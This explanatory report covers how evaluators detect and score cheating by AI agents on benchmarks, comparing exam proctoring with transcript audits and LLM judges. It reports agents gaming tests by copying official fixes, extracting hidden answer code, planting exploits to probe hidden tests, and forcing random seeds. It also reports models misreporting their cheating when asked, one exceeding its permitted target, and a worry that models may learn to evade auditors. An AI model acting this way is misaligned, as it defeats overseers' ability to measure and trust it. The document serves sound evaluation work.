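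An agent's result on one related task is weak evidence of whether it can do the original, because capable agents sometimes fail and weak ones sometimes succeed. Suppose agents that can do the original task solve 80% of related tasks, while those that cannot do it solve 30%. Setting one related task and flagging every agent that fails would catch 70% of the incapable agents and wrongly flag 20% of the capable ones. Setting five and flagging every agent that solves fewer than three would catch about 84% and wrongly flag about 6%.

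These follow-up tasks test whether the agent has the capability, which is usually what the score was supposed to show. They don't show how it passed the first time. Many of the agents that cheated in Kouremetis and colleagues' study could probably have solved the puzzles themselves, and agents like these would pass the follow-up tasks too. To find out whether an agent copied, the evaluator needs a record of the run.

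## Watching the test taker: online proctoring and transcript audits

Online proctors and transcript auditors may notice copying that isn't visible in the finished work. But they have to pick it out from a lot of ordinary behavior, and studies of both proctoring and transcript audits have found missed cheating and false alarms.

### Six students who cheated on purpose

Researchers can measure how well a monitoring system works by asking some people to cheat, because they then know who did. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues did this at the University of Twente in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). Thirty computer science students took a mock version of an exam they had already sat. The researchers asked six of them to cheat, mainly by technical means, and five to act nervously. The other 19 took the test as usual.

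Proctorio, a commercial system, records students' sound, video and typing, compares each student with the group, and calculates a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The test ran in a full-screen browser that blocked other tabs and programs. The cheaters got around this with virtual machines, which run a second operating system inside a window, and with audio calls and WhatsApp messages. Proctorio flagged none of them. It also flagged none of the honest students, including the nervous ones, but this doesn't show that it can tell honest students from cheaters, because it flagged no one.

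Staff members also reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated. They caught one of the six cheaters and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. Their review depended partly on the software, because they watched a whole recording only if its suspicion score was above 30, and just spot-checked it if the score was 20 or lower. They found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted. They also could not see what students were holding below chest height, outside the laptop camera's view.

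The researchers then adjusted Proctorio's settings to try to expose the six cheaters, whose identities they now knew. Three remained undetectable whatever the settings. Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio had not collected enough data to expose these three, so reviewing its output more carefully would not have helped.

Six cheaters are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A system that catches 40% of cheaters would miss all six about one time in 20. These students also had unusual technical skill and could plan together. But simpler methods may not be easier to catch, since cheat sheets were almost undetectable in an earlier informal trial.

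### Why proctored students score lower

Proctoring could still deter cheating. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) studied 147 students in nine sections of an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. Every section banned notes and other resources, but only four of the nine instructors used video proctoring, and most of those four used it for only some of their tests. After adjusting for test difficulty and length, the researchers found that students scored 17 percentage points lower when a camera was recording them.

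Students also used 20% of the allotted time on proctored tests, compared with 41% on unproctored ones. The researchers had expected this difference because looking up answers takes time. Both results fit the idea that many students consulted forbidden material on unproctored tests and that the camera stopped them from doing so on proctored ones.

Anxiety is another possible explanation, since students may think less clearly on camera and nervous students may hurry to finish. Scores and times alone are not enough to distinguish anxiety from deterrence. The instructors also chose which tests to proctor, and if they chose tests on which they expected weak results or cheating, the comparison would exaggerate the camera's effect. The statistical model allowed for differences between students and between sections, and three sections had both proctored and unproctored tests, so this selection probably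 doesn't explain the whole gap. Students in the proctored sections did not know beforehand which tests would be proctored, so they are unlikely to have revised differently for them.

Deterrence is probably the main cause of the 17-point gap, but the gap is unusually large. It is well over one standard deviation, whereas Steger and colleagues found an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Definitions of medical terms are very easy to look up, which may partly explain why the gap is so large. Alessio and colleagues also cite three earlier studies that found no difference between supervised and unsupervised students.

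One section used a browser that blocked other programs on the computer but did not record video and could not stop students from using a phone. Its students scored about 7 points higher than unproctored students, but the browser may not be the reason, because a single instructor taught them all.

Proctoring software that catches nobody could still be useful as a deterrent. Most of the Twente students believed that proctoring would discourage cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo. This effect depends on what test takers believe, and evaluators know little about how agents respond to being watched. Kouremetis and colleagues warned agents of monitoring in their severe prompt, but some cheated anyway.

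### What Dartmouth read into its logs

In 2021 Dartmouth College's medical school accused 17 students of cheating, based on access logs from Canvas, the website where it keeps course materials. According to the New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021), the case began when a faculty member reported possible cheating in remote exams. Exam software blocked study materials on the device students used for the test, but the school also required them to keep a backup device nearby. Officials suspected that some students had used the backup device to read Canvas pages. They checked the logs for more than 3,000 exam sittings and found 38 possible cases.

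The school's technical staff had looked for activity on a course's home page followed by activity on a study page related to the exam question. They took this sequence as a sign that a person was reading and choosing where to go next. But students often left dozens of Canvas pages open, and an open page can contact the server when nobody is using it. The newspaper examined the Canvas code and found instances of this.

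The digital rights group EFF (2021), which took the students' side, reviewed some of the logs. It found that devices sometimes requested files in the same second that the student was entering information into the exam, and that most of the files had little to do with the test. Canvas warned in its documentation against using these data to investigate individuals.

The school replied that it had discounted automatic activity and that a consulting firm had validated its analysis. It dismissed seven cases and penalized the other ten students, with sanctions including suspension and expulsion. In June it dropped all the charges after receiving new information from the company behind Canvas, and the dean apologized, according to Valley News' *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021).

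Nine of the ten had pleaded guilty, but a guilty plea does not prove that a student cheated. One of the nine told The New York Times that he had not cheated and had pleaded guilty because the student affairs office suggested this would lead to a better outcome. (The dean denied that the office had given such advice.) Dropping the charges does not prove that nobody cheated, either. The logs recorded requests from a device, so they could not establish what a person had done. The size of the search also increased the risk of false positives. If open pages produced the suspicious pattern in just 1% of honest sittings, a search of 3,000 would flag about 30 honest ones.

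Evaluators of agents make the same mistake if they treat a leaked page in an agent's search results as proof of copying. The web-address check used by Han and colleagues has this weakness.

### From a transcript to a finding

A transcript of an agent's commands is usually better evidence than Dartmouth's logs, because the agent chose each command. The difficulty is length. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that a single task can take 100 million tokens or more, a token being a word or part of one. Nobody can read hundreds of such transcripts closely, so evaluators combine software with human review. A thorough audit has five steps:

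1. The evaluator saves the task, its rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output.
2. A program searches the transcript for warning signs, such as a benchmark's name in a search query, a download from the project's public repository or a command that opens the grader's files.
3. A language model, called the judge, reads the transcript with a written definition of copying and cites the passages that support its verdict. It can notice things that no fixed pattern would match, such as a reworded solution on a blog.
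4. If the program and the judge disagree, the judge looks at the run again with the program's evidence.
5. A person checks the flagged runs against the original commands, and also reads a sample of the cleared ones to see what the software missed.

The audit of 22 models by Kouremetis and colleagues combined the same elements.

Suppose an agent working on the Django username task downloads a file from Django's repository. The program flags the download because it came from the project's own site. The judge finds that the file belongs to a later release and contains the repaired pattern. The person then checks the order of events. If the agent changed `$` to `\Z` after the download, it probably copied the fix. If it had already made the change, it may only have been checking its work. If the file had been unrelated to usernames, the flag would have been a false alarm.

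The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, describes a narrower audit of four agent benchmarks on which agents could reach reference solutions through the code history or a web search. Poolside removed the history from the test machines and built a judge to look for these two strategies. Using the judge and manual review, it found no significant cheating in its own models' runs. This is good evidence about the two known routes, but a judge designed to find them could easily miss a third.

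### Why evaluators can't just ask the agent

Asking the agent whether it cheated could save an evaluator a lot of work. AISI tried this in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a secret string. AISI first identified cheating by having a language model read each run's full record and label the run and its individual actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cheating that staff had already found by hand. The resulting counts are still minimums. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models were not consistently better or worse.

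The models did not reliably mention their cheating when AISI asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, so an evaluator who relied on their answers would miss much of it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable sign of cheating either, because many models cheated without discussing it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that the monitor labeled as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

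Written reasoning can therefore help show that an agent copied, as when GPT-5.2 wrote that it remembered a Django release, but an agent that doesn't mention copying may still have done it. For this reason, Cole and colleagues count an attempt to cheat in their OWE-Bench audit only when the commands themselves show its purpose, so a model that writes little gets the same treatment as one that explains every step. Attempts count even if the agent reversed them or a safeguard blocked them. The researchers left 11 borderline cases out of the count, such as one in which an agent briefly edited a local build script, but published them so that readers can disagree.

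AISI also has staff review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results, though it cannot count cases that reviewers missed. The review is also slow, and AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave outside evaluators too little time for it.

### Linking a suspicious action to the score

Shao and colleagues designed an audit method, HackDetect, to check whether a run meets their three conditions for a misleading score: exposure, use and credit. It starts from the rules of the test, including which resources the agent may use and what should stay hidden. A program picks out parts of the transcript that might matter, and a judge, GPT-5.5, reviews them one at a time. The judge can open more of the saved files, but it can't run commands or search the web. It has to cite a particular event, line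 or grader message for each condition. A final check rejects any verdict that cites something missing from the record.

The judge needs the rules because a shortcut may look like ordinary code. In one demonstration, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with random rewards. It tried about 200,000 seeds (starting values for a random number generator) until one reproduced the first round. It could then predict every later round and always choose the best option. The agent did not open any private files, and a reviewer who did not know how the test produced its random numbers could have mistaken the code for an unusual but legitimate method.

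Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the runs. The table groups their results by how they selected the runs.

| Runs audited | Number | Runs with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science, passing runs only | 494 | 331 (67%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (67%) |
| Five benchmarks, runs chosen because they looked suspicious | 478 | 55 (12%) |
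| All other runs | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) |

The overall rate of 18% means little because more than three quarters of the findings come from Frontier Science alone. Some of the findings also don't involve copying. In WildClawBench, a set of long practical tasks, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission, which is a serious fault in the test, but the agent had no answer to copy.

The researchers measured the gap $G$ between the score with the shortcut and the score without it in five cases, and it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the smallest gap, from Frontier Science, involves answers in published sources. The largest comes from the empty WildClawBench submission. Two others come from tests of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, whose builders had published both scores. The range therefore shows how much a shortcut can raise a score, but it does not estimate how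 much copying usually adds.

$G$ also describes only the affected runs, so the effect on a benchmark's average depends on how common they are. A shortcut worth 0.60 that agents used in 5% of runs would raise the average by 0.03, or 3 points out of 100. One worth 0.20 that they used in half the runs would raise it by 10 points. An audit that reports only its most dramatic case cannot show how much shortcuts raised the average.

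HackDetect's verdicts matched the human labels on all 21 hand-labeled runs from a machine-learning benchmark. Some of these runs were designed to mislead the judge, with the agent reading a hidden file but not using it. HackDetect made more mistakes on Frontier Science. At those error rates, if agents copied in only 5% of runs, about one in five flags would be correct.

### False alarms

Simple pattern searches can raise many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) tests whether agents can build other agents for a simulated business. Before scoring any runs, the researchers checked that nothing within the agents' reach gave away the hidden test cases. A program searched the agents' files, model calls and event logs for suspicious text and produced 348 hits. People read every hit in context and found no real leaks. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents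 also used for test cases they invented.

The researchers had deliberately made the search oversensitive, so they expected false alarms. These would have done harm only if somebody had reported the 348 hits as leaks. The result does not show how well the search finds leaks, because there were apparently none to find. Evaluators can measure that by planting leaks. Mohl and colleagues altered tasks to create known faults while developing their judges.

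They then compared two judges with human graders on real transcripts. One fault they looked for was access to information that let an agent pass without doing the intended task. This includes overly revealing instructions and apparent memorization as well as copying. The graders checked 333 of 1,081 transcripts, and the researchers adjusted the results to represent the full set.

| A run counts as flagged if | Real cases caught | Clean runs cleared | Flags that were right |
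|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 flags it | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags it | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Either model flags it | 75% | 80% | 37% |
| The average of their grades, rounded down, is high enough | 39% | 96% | 64% |

The rule in the third row suits a first search, because people can discard false alarms but won't see the runs that the software clears. They would read a little over a quarter of the transcripts and still miss a quarter of the real cases. The rule in the last row saves reading time but misses most of the real cases. All these figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the graders could see the judges' verdicts while making their own.

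Many of the false alarms came from judges treating legitimate parts of the test as cheating. Both models flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where the task is to break into a system and obtain secret information. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged the customer's ordinary messages as leaked information. Before trusting a judge on a new benchmark, an evaluator should give it a description of legitimate work on that benchmark and compare its verdicts with a person's on a few dozen runs.

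The judges also found cases that people would have struggled to find. In a SWE-bench Verified run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the code history, opened the official fix for a Django bug and copied it, including the comments. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one task was to identify the labels of two lines in a plot. The agent was supposed to run three programs to produce the plot, but GPT-5.4 read the labels from the plotting code instead.

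### How many transcripts to check

An audit that finds nothing is convincing only if it covered enough runs. Let $r$ be the share of runs with a leak, $s$ the reader's sensitivity and $n$ the number of randomly chosen transcripts. The chance of finding no leaks at all is

$$(1-rs)^n.$$

Suppose 5% of runs contain a leak and a human reader catches 80% of the leaks. Each transcript then has a 4% chance of producing a finding, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is about 5%. An evaluator who reads 75 transcripts and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain a leak. Mohl and colleagues give this figure of 75 transcripts, and about 120 for a judge that catches only half of the leaks.

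The rarer the copying, the more transcripts an evaluator has to read to rule it out. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand, about what CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, would take roughly 3,700 randomly chosen transcripts. Searching every transcript for warning signs and reading the matches is far more practical, though it finds only copying that leaves one of those signs.

### What a transcript leaves out

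An evaluator can record every command an agent sends to the test machine if the commands pass through the evaluator's own software. Several people can check the same transcript. Transcript audits also avoid a privacy problem with online proctoring, which requires some students to let a company film their bedrooms.

A transcript can omit much of what a command does. An agent may write a program that downloads hundreds of pages and prints only a final number, and the transcript will contain the program and the number but not the pages. Evaluators can close this gap by recording network traffic outside the test machine, where the agent can't alter the record.

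Commercial agents are harder to audit. If a company runs an agent's searches on its own servers, an outside evaluator may receive only the final answer and a list of cited pages. An agent could read a leaked answer key but cite a textbook, and the evaluator would have no record of the copying. Even AISI, a government institute, did not have complete access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An evaluator can ask the company for complete logs or run the model in separate software that keeps them. The second option tests a different system from the one customers use, because the search tool and instructions will differ.

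No transcript can show everything a model remembers from training. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into D-Tale, a program for viewing data. It wrote that the program's built-in secret key was known to be "Dtale" and used the key to forge a login cookie, though it had not found the key anywhere on the test machine. Both judges and the human grader rated this as only a possible fault, because the agent might have been using general security knowledge or recalling the solution to that task. The missing search was a clue in that run, but a model that remembers a one-line repair may still open the right file, run the tests and make the change, and its transcript will look just like honest work.

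## How to score a run in which the agent copied

When an audit finds that an agent copied, the evaluator still has to score the run. A copied pass doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task itself, because an agent that can repair a bug may still download the official fix if that is quicker. The transcript is of limited help because the evaluator needs to know what the agent would have done with nothing to copy.

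### Four ways to count a copied pass

If an agent passes a task by copying, an evaluator can count the run as a success, count it as a failure, exclude it, or rerun the task with the leak removed. The first three options rely on a guess about what the agent would have done without copying.

Suppose an agent attempts $N$ tasks once each. It passes $S$ of them cleanly and $C$ by copying, and in another $D$ it tries to copy but fails the task anyway. Then

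$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{S+C}{N}, \qquad \text{solve rate} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

Evaluators usually want a different figure, which is how often the agent would pass if there were no leak. Let $u$ be the share of the $C$ copied passes that it would have passed anyway, and $v$ the share of the $D$ failed runs that it would have passed if it had worked on the task instead. If its other runs would have gone the same way, then

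$$\text{leak-free rate} = \frac{S + uC + vD}{N}.$$

| Treatment of copied passes | Score | Assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | $(S+C)/N$ | The agent would have passed them all | Too high |
| Count as failures | $S/N$ | It would have failed them all | Too low |
| Leave out | $S/(N-C)$ | It would have passed them as often as the other tasks | Too high if it copied on hard tasks |
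| Rerun without the leak | $(S+\text{passes in the rerun})/N$ | The rerun is a fair second attempt | Depends on what the block removes |

The few estimates of $u$ are far from both 0 and 1. In Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns, $u$ was 8 of 11 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 of 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 22-model Cybench study, it would be about 63% if every extra clean pass under the severe prompt replaced a cheated one, though some probably replaced failures. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite CTFusion, where an instruction not to cheat lowered the pass rate by 29%. The value of $u$ varies with the model and the tasks, so an evaluator can't reuse an estimate from another test.

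Leaving out runs in which the agent copied favors agents that copy when they are stuck. An agent that solves 10 easy tasks and copies the answers to 90 hard ones would score 100%, because only the 10 easy tasks would count. Something like this happened on Cybench, where just over half of the cheated passes at baseline were on five puzzles that no agent passed without cheating.

Evaluators can reasonably exclude a run that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) excludes runs only for infrastructure faults outside the agent's control. It counts a run that reaches the time limit as unsolved, because the agent has used its full allowance. Copying is more like running out of time than a server fault, since it depends on the agent and often on how hard the task is.

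Papers also differ in which runs they exclude and what they call the resulting score. The "solve rate" in *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, excludes runs that timed out and is unrelated to copying. The paper reports its results under three rules. Counting timeouts and unusable submissions as failures lowered the average scores by at most 1.25 points, because only 8 of 792 graded runs were affected. The choice of rule matters far more when copying affects most of an agent's runs, which can happen.

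### When the two rates are bounds

The leak-free rate lies between the solve rate and the pass rate if three conditions hold:

- **The audit found every copied pass.** If it missed some, the solve rate counts them as clean and may be too high to serve as a lower bound. False alarms do less damage, because they only make the lower bound lower.
- **Removing the leak would not change the clean runs.** A block that also removes honest material can break this condition.
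- **Failed attempts to copy would have failed anyway.** An agent that spends its whole run hunting for a write-up may have been able to solve the puzzle. If so, the upper bound is $(S+C+D)/N$, which can be well above the pass rate.

Even then, the bounds apply to the runs that took place. A second set of runs can fall outside them by chance.

### Claude Opus 4.8 on 23 hacking puzzles

Different ways of treating runs that involve cheating can produce very different scores. In Kouremetis and colleagues' baseline runs, which included no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 of the 23 Cybench puzzles cleanly and 11 with cheating, and it tried to cheat and failed on the other 4. It had no failures without cheating, so leaving out every run that involved cheating would leave only its 8 clean passes.

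| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| Count only clean passes | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Leave out the 11 cheated passes | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Leave out all 15 runs with cheating | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The same model passed 20 puzzles (87%) without cheating when the standard prompt told it not to cheat. It still tried to cheat in two runs, and failed both. The 83% pass rate was therefore close to what the model could do, although it had cheated in more than half of those passes. The 35% clean pass rate was correct, but it was a very poor estimate of the model's skill, partly because the study defines cheating so broadly.

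The agent attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so a difference of up to four puzzles means little. The rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 83% and 87% is a single puzzle. Under the severe prompt, the model never tried to cheat, yet it passed only 14 puzzles (61%). The threat of automatic failure may have made it too cautious. The drop of six puzzles could also be chance, since among 22 models, one may well vary that much.

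How copied runs are scored also affects rankings. At baseline, Opus 4.8 tied for second by pass rate but came eighth by solve rate. Under the standard prompt, it had the most clean passes of any model. A buyer who chose by baseline solve rate would have rejected what may have been the best model for the job.

The published counts also allow a rough check of the bounds. The average solve rate under the standard prompt (36.0%) was, as expected, between the average baseline solve rate (26.1%) and the average baseline pass rate (41.5%). But only 6 of the 21 models with valid runs fell within their own bounds. Nine had more clean passes under the standard prompt than total passes at baseline, and six had fewer clean passes than at baseline. All 15 missed by four puzzles or fewer, so chance may explain the misses. An instruction is also an imperfect substitute for removing the leak. With 23 puzzles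 and one run of each, the bounds give some information about the group of models but little about any particular one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

How evaluators treat a copied run can matter even more when they calculate the score from a curve fitted to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

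METR reports a model's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that METR expects the agent to complete with 50% probability. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

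To estimate the horizon, METR runs the agent about six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

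An invented example shows why this method is so sensitive to copying. An agent passes 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks, all cleanly. On 16-hour tasks it has ten runs, with 2 clean passes, 5 copied passes and 3 failures without copying. Fitting the curve to these two points gives:

| Copied passes | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | About 6 hours |
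| Left out | 40% | About 10 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | About 420 hours |

If copied passes count as successes, the success rate falls only from 80% on two-hour tasks to 70% on 16-hour tasks. The curve is then so flat that it doesn't reach 50% until a task length of 420 hours, even though the agent never attempted a task longer than 16 hours.

METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It uses "cheating" to include exploiting bugs in the test as well as breaking a task's rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

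| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide. METR's tasks at the time also gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates were far above that.

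Each interval assumes one way of scoring runs in which the agent copied, so a reader who sees only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" will underestimate the uncertainty. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures multiplies the estimate by at least 24. By comparison, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a large systematic error in the human completion times would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

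The standard figure could also mislead readers about progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been no better than that, or it may have cheated on long tasks it could have done honestly.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

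In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should reduce the need to extrapolate, but if an agent cheats on them too, METR will face the same choice about how to count them.

### Rescoring Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Anthropic's correction to Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score was much smaller. In the multi-agent version, in which one agent directs several others, an improved check flagged 11 answers out of 1,266. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right. The published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The other two scores below are calculated from the same counts.

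| Treatment of the 11 flagged answers | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 1,099 of 1,266 | 86.81% |
| Count as failures | 1,088 of 1,266 | 85.94% |
| Left out | 1,088 of 1,255 | 86.69% |
| Rerun without the leaks | 1,096 of 1,266 | 86.57% |

The scores under the different treatments spanned less than a point, because copying affected fewer than 1% of the questions. On the 23 Cybench puzzles, they spanned 65 points. An evaluator can calculate this range before deciding whether a rerun is worthwhile. If no treatment would change a ranking or a decision, it is enough to mark the copied answers wrong and report having done so.

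For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If the model would have got two of the three right in a rerun, the score should have been 83.89%, but a difference of 0.16 percentage points hardly matters.

Anthropic has scored copying in different ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, it graded confirmed cases as incorrect. In its report on the later Claude Opus 4.7, it excluded cheated runs from software engineering scores, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Both choices may have been reasonable, but anyone comparing scores has to check which rule applies to each.

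Because Anthropic reran only flagged passes, the rerun could lower the score but never raise it. A fairer rerun would also include failed runs in which the agent found or looked for a leak. Rerunning a few search questions takes little compute. For tasks that would take a person days, each attempt may take a lot, and the evaluator has to repair the test before running it again.

### A penalty or a separate score

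Many evaluators count copied runs as failures because they think an agent should be penalized for cheating, much as a school gives a cheating student zero. There are good practical arguments for this. The rule is easy to apply, and it doesn't require anyone to guess what the agent would have done without copying. It also gives developers a reason to train models that follow instructions, because cheating lowers their scores. And users gain little when an agent completes a task by doing something they have forbidden.

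The score then depends on both the agent's skill and how often it copies. A score of 35% could mean that the agent can solve only a third of the tasks, or that it can solve most of them but often looks up the answer. A buyer needs another model if the agent lacks the skill, but if it copies when nobody has told it not to, a sentence in the prompt may be enough to stop it, as it was for Opus 4.8.

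A penalty is also hard to justify when the agent broke no rule, as in the Open Library repair and the baseline runs on Cybench. The capability score still needs correcting in those cases.

A developer can avoid the penalty by training a model not to cheat, but also, perhaps unintentionally, by training it to cheat in ways that auditors miss. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to evade detection.

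It is better to report two scores. The capability score should come from runs without the leak or, if there are none, from the solve rate and pass rate together. The rule-following score should be the share of runs in which the agent broke or tried to break a rule it had been given. In the notation above, that is $(C+D)/N$ when a rule forbids copying. Failed attempts count because an agent that tries to read a locked answer file has still disobeyed.

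*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faulty systems, shows how to make the rule-following score more informative. It distinguishes suspicious actions, such as looking for solution files, from deliberate strategies to pass the checks without the intended repair, and it counts the successful strategies separately. An evaluator who combines these categories can't tell an agent that only looked in a folder from one that passed by cheating.

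A purpose-built test can measure rule-following better than an ordinary benchmark, where agents get different opportunities to cheat. OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers obedience to restrictions in its alignment chapter and assesses capabilities separately. A 0% result on one test doesn't mean a model never breaks rules, but it is far easier to interpret than a few points lost from a hacking score.

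The case for a penalty is strongest for a public leaderboard with a single headline number and many entrants who want to win. The solve rate is a better headline number there than the pass rate, provided the rules forbade copying and every entrant's runs went through the same audit. The leaderboard should still publish the pass rate beside it.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

When an evaluation tests whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, a score that is too low is usually the more serious error, because it could lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. A score that is too high may delay the release or lead to needless restrictions, but further testing can correct the error before anyone is harmed.

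Counting copied passes as failures understates how dangerous a model is. A safety team that looked only at Claude Opus 4.8's baseline solve rate would have recorded that it failed about two thirds of these hacking puzzles, but it solved 20 of 23 when told to do them honestly. This scoring also makes a model look less dangerous the more it cheats, although a willingness to break rules is itself a risk.

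A cautious evaluator should therefore assume that the model might be able to do a task it passed by copying, until a rerun shows otherwise. The upper bound on the model's score should also count failed attempts to copy as passes, which would have made it 100% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic already applies similar caution to differences between versions of a model. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities, it tested several snapshots from training and considered every snapshot's scores, often using the highest.

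A cautious upper bound can be too high to guide any decision. If METR had taken "over 270 hours" at face value, it might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could do months of expert work unaided. High scores from copying can also lead developers to retire a test too early. Kouremetis and colleagues criticize Anthropic for declaring Cybench saturated after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task, without checking the transcripts for cheating. For a risk assessment, assuming that the model could solve every task was the safer mistake. But a developer that retires a test for this reason can no longer use it to see whether the next model is more capable, so it should first rerun the copied tasks without the leak.
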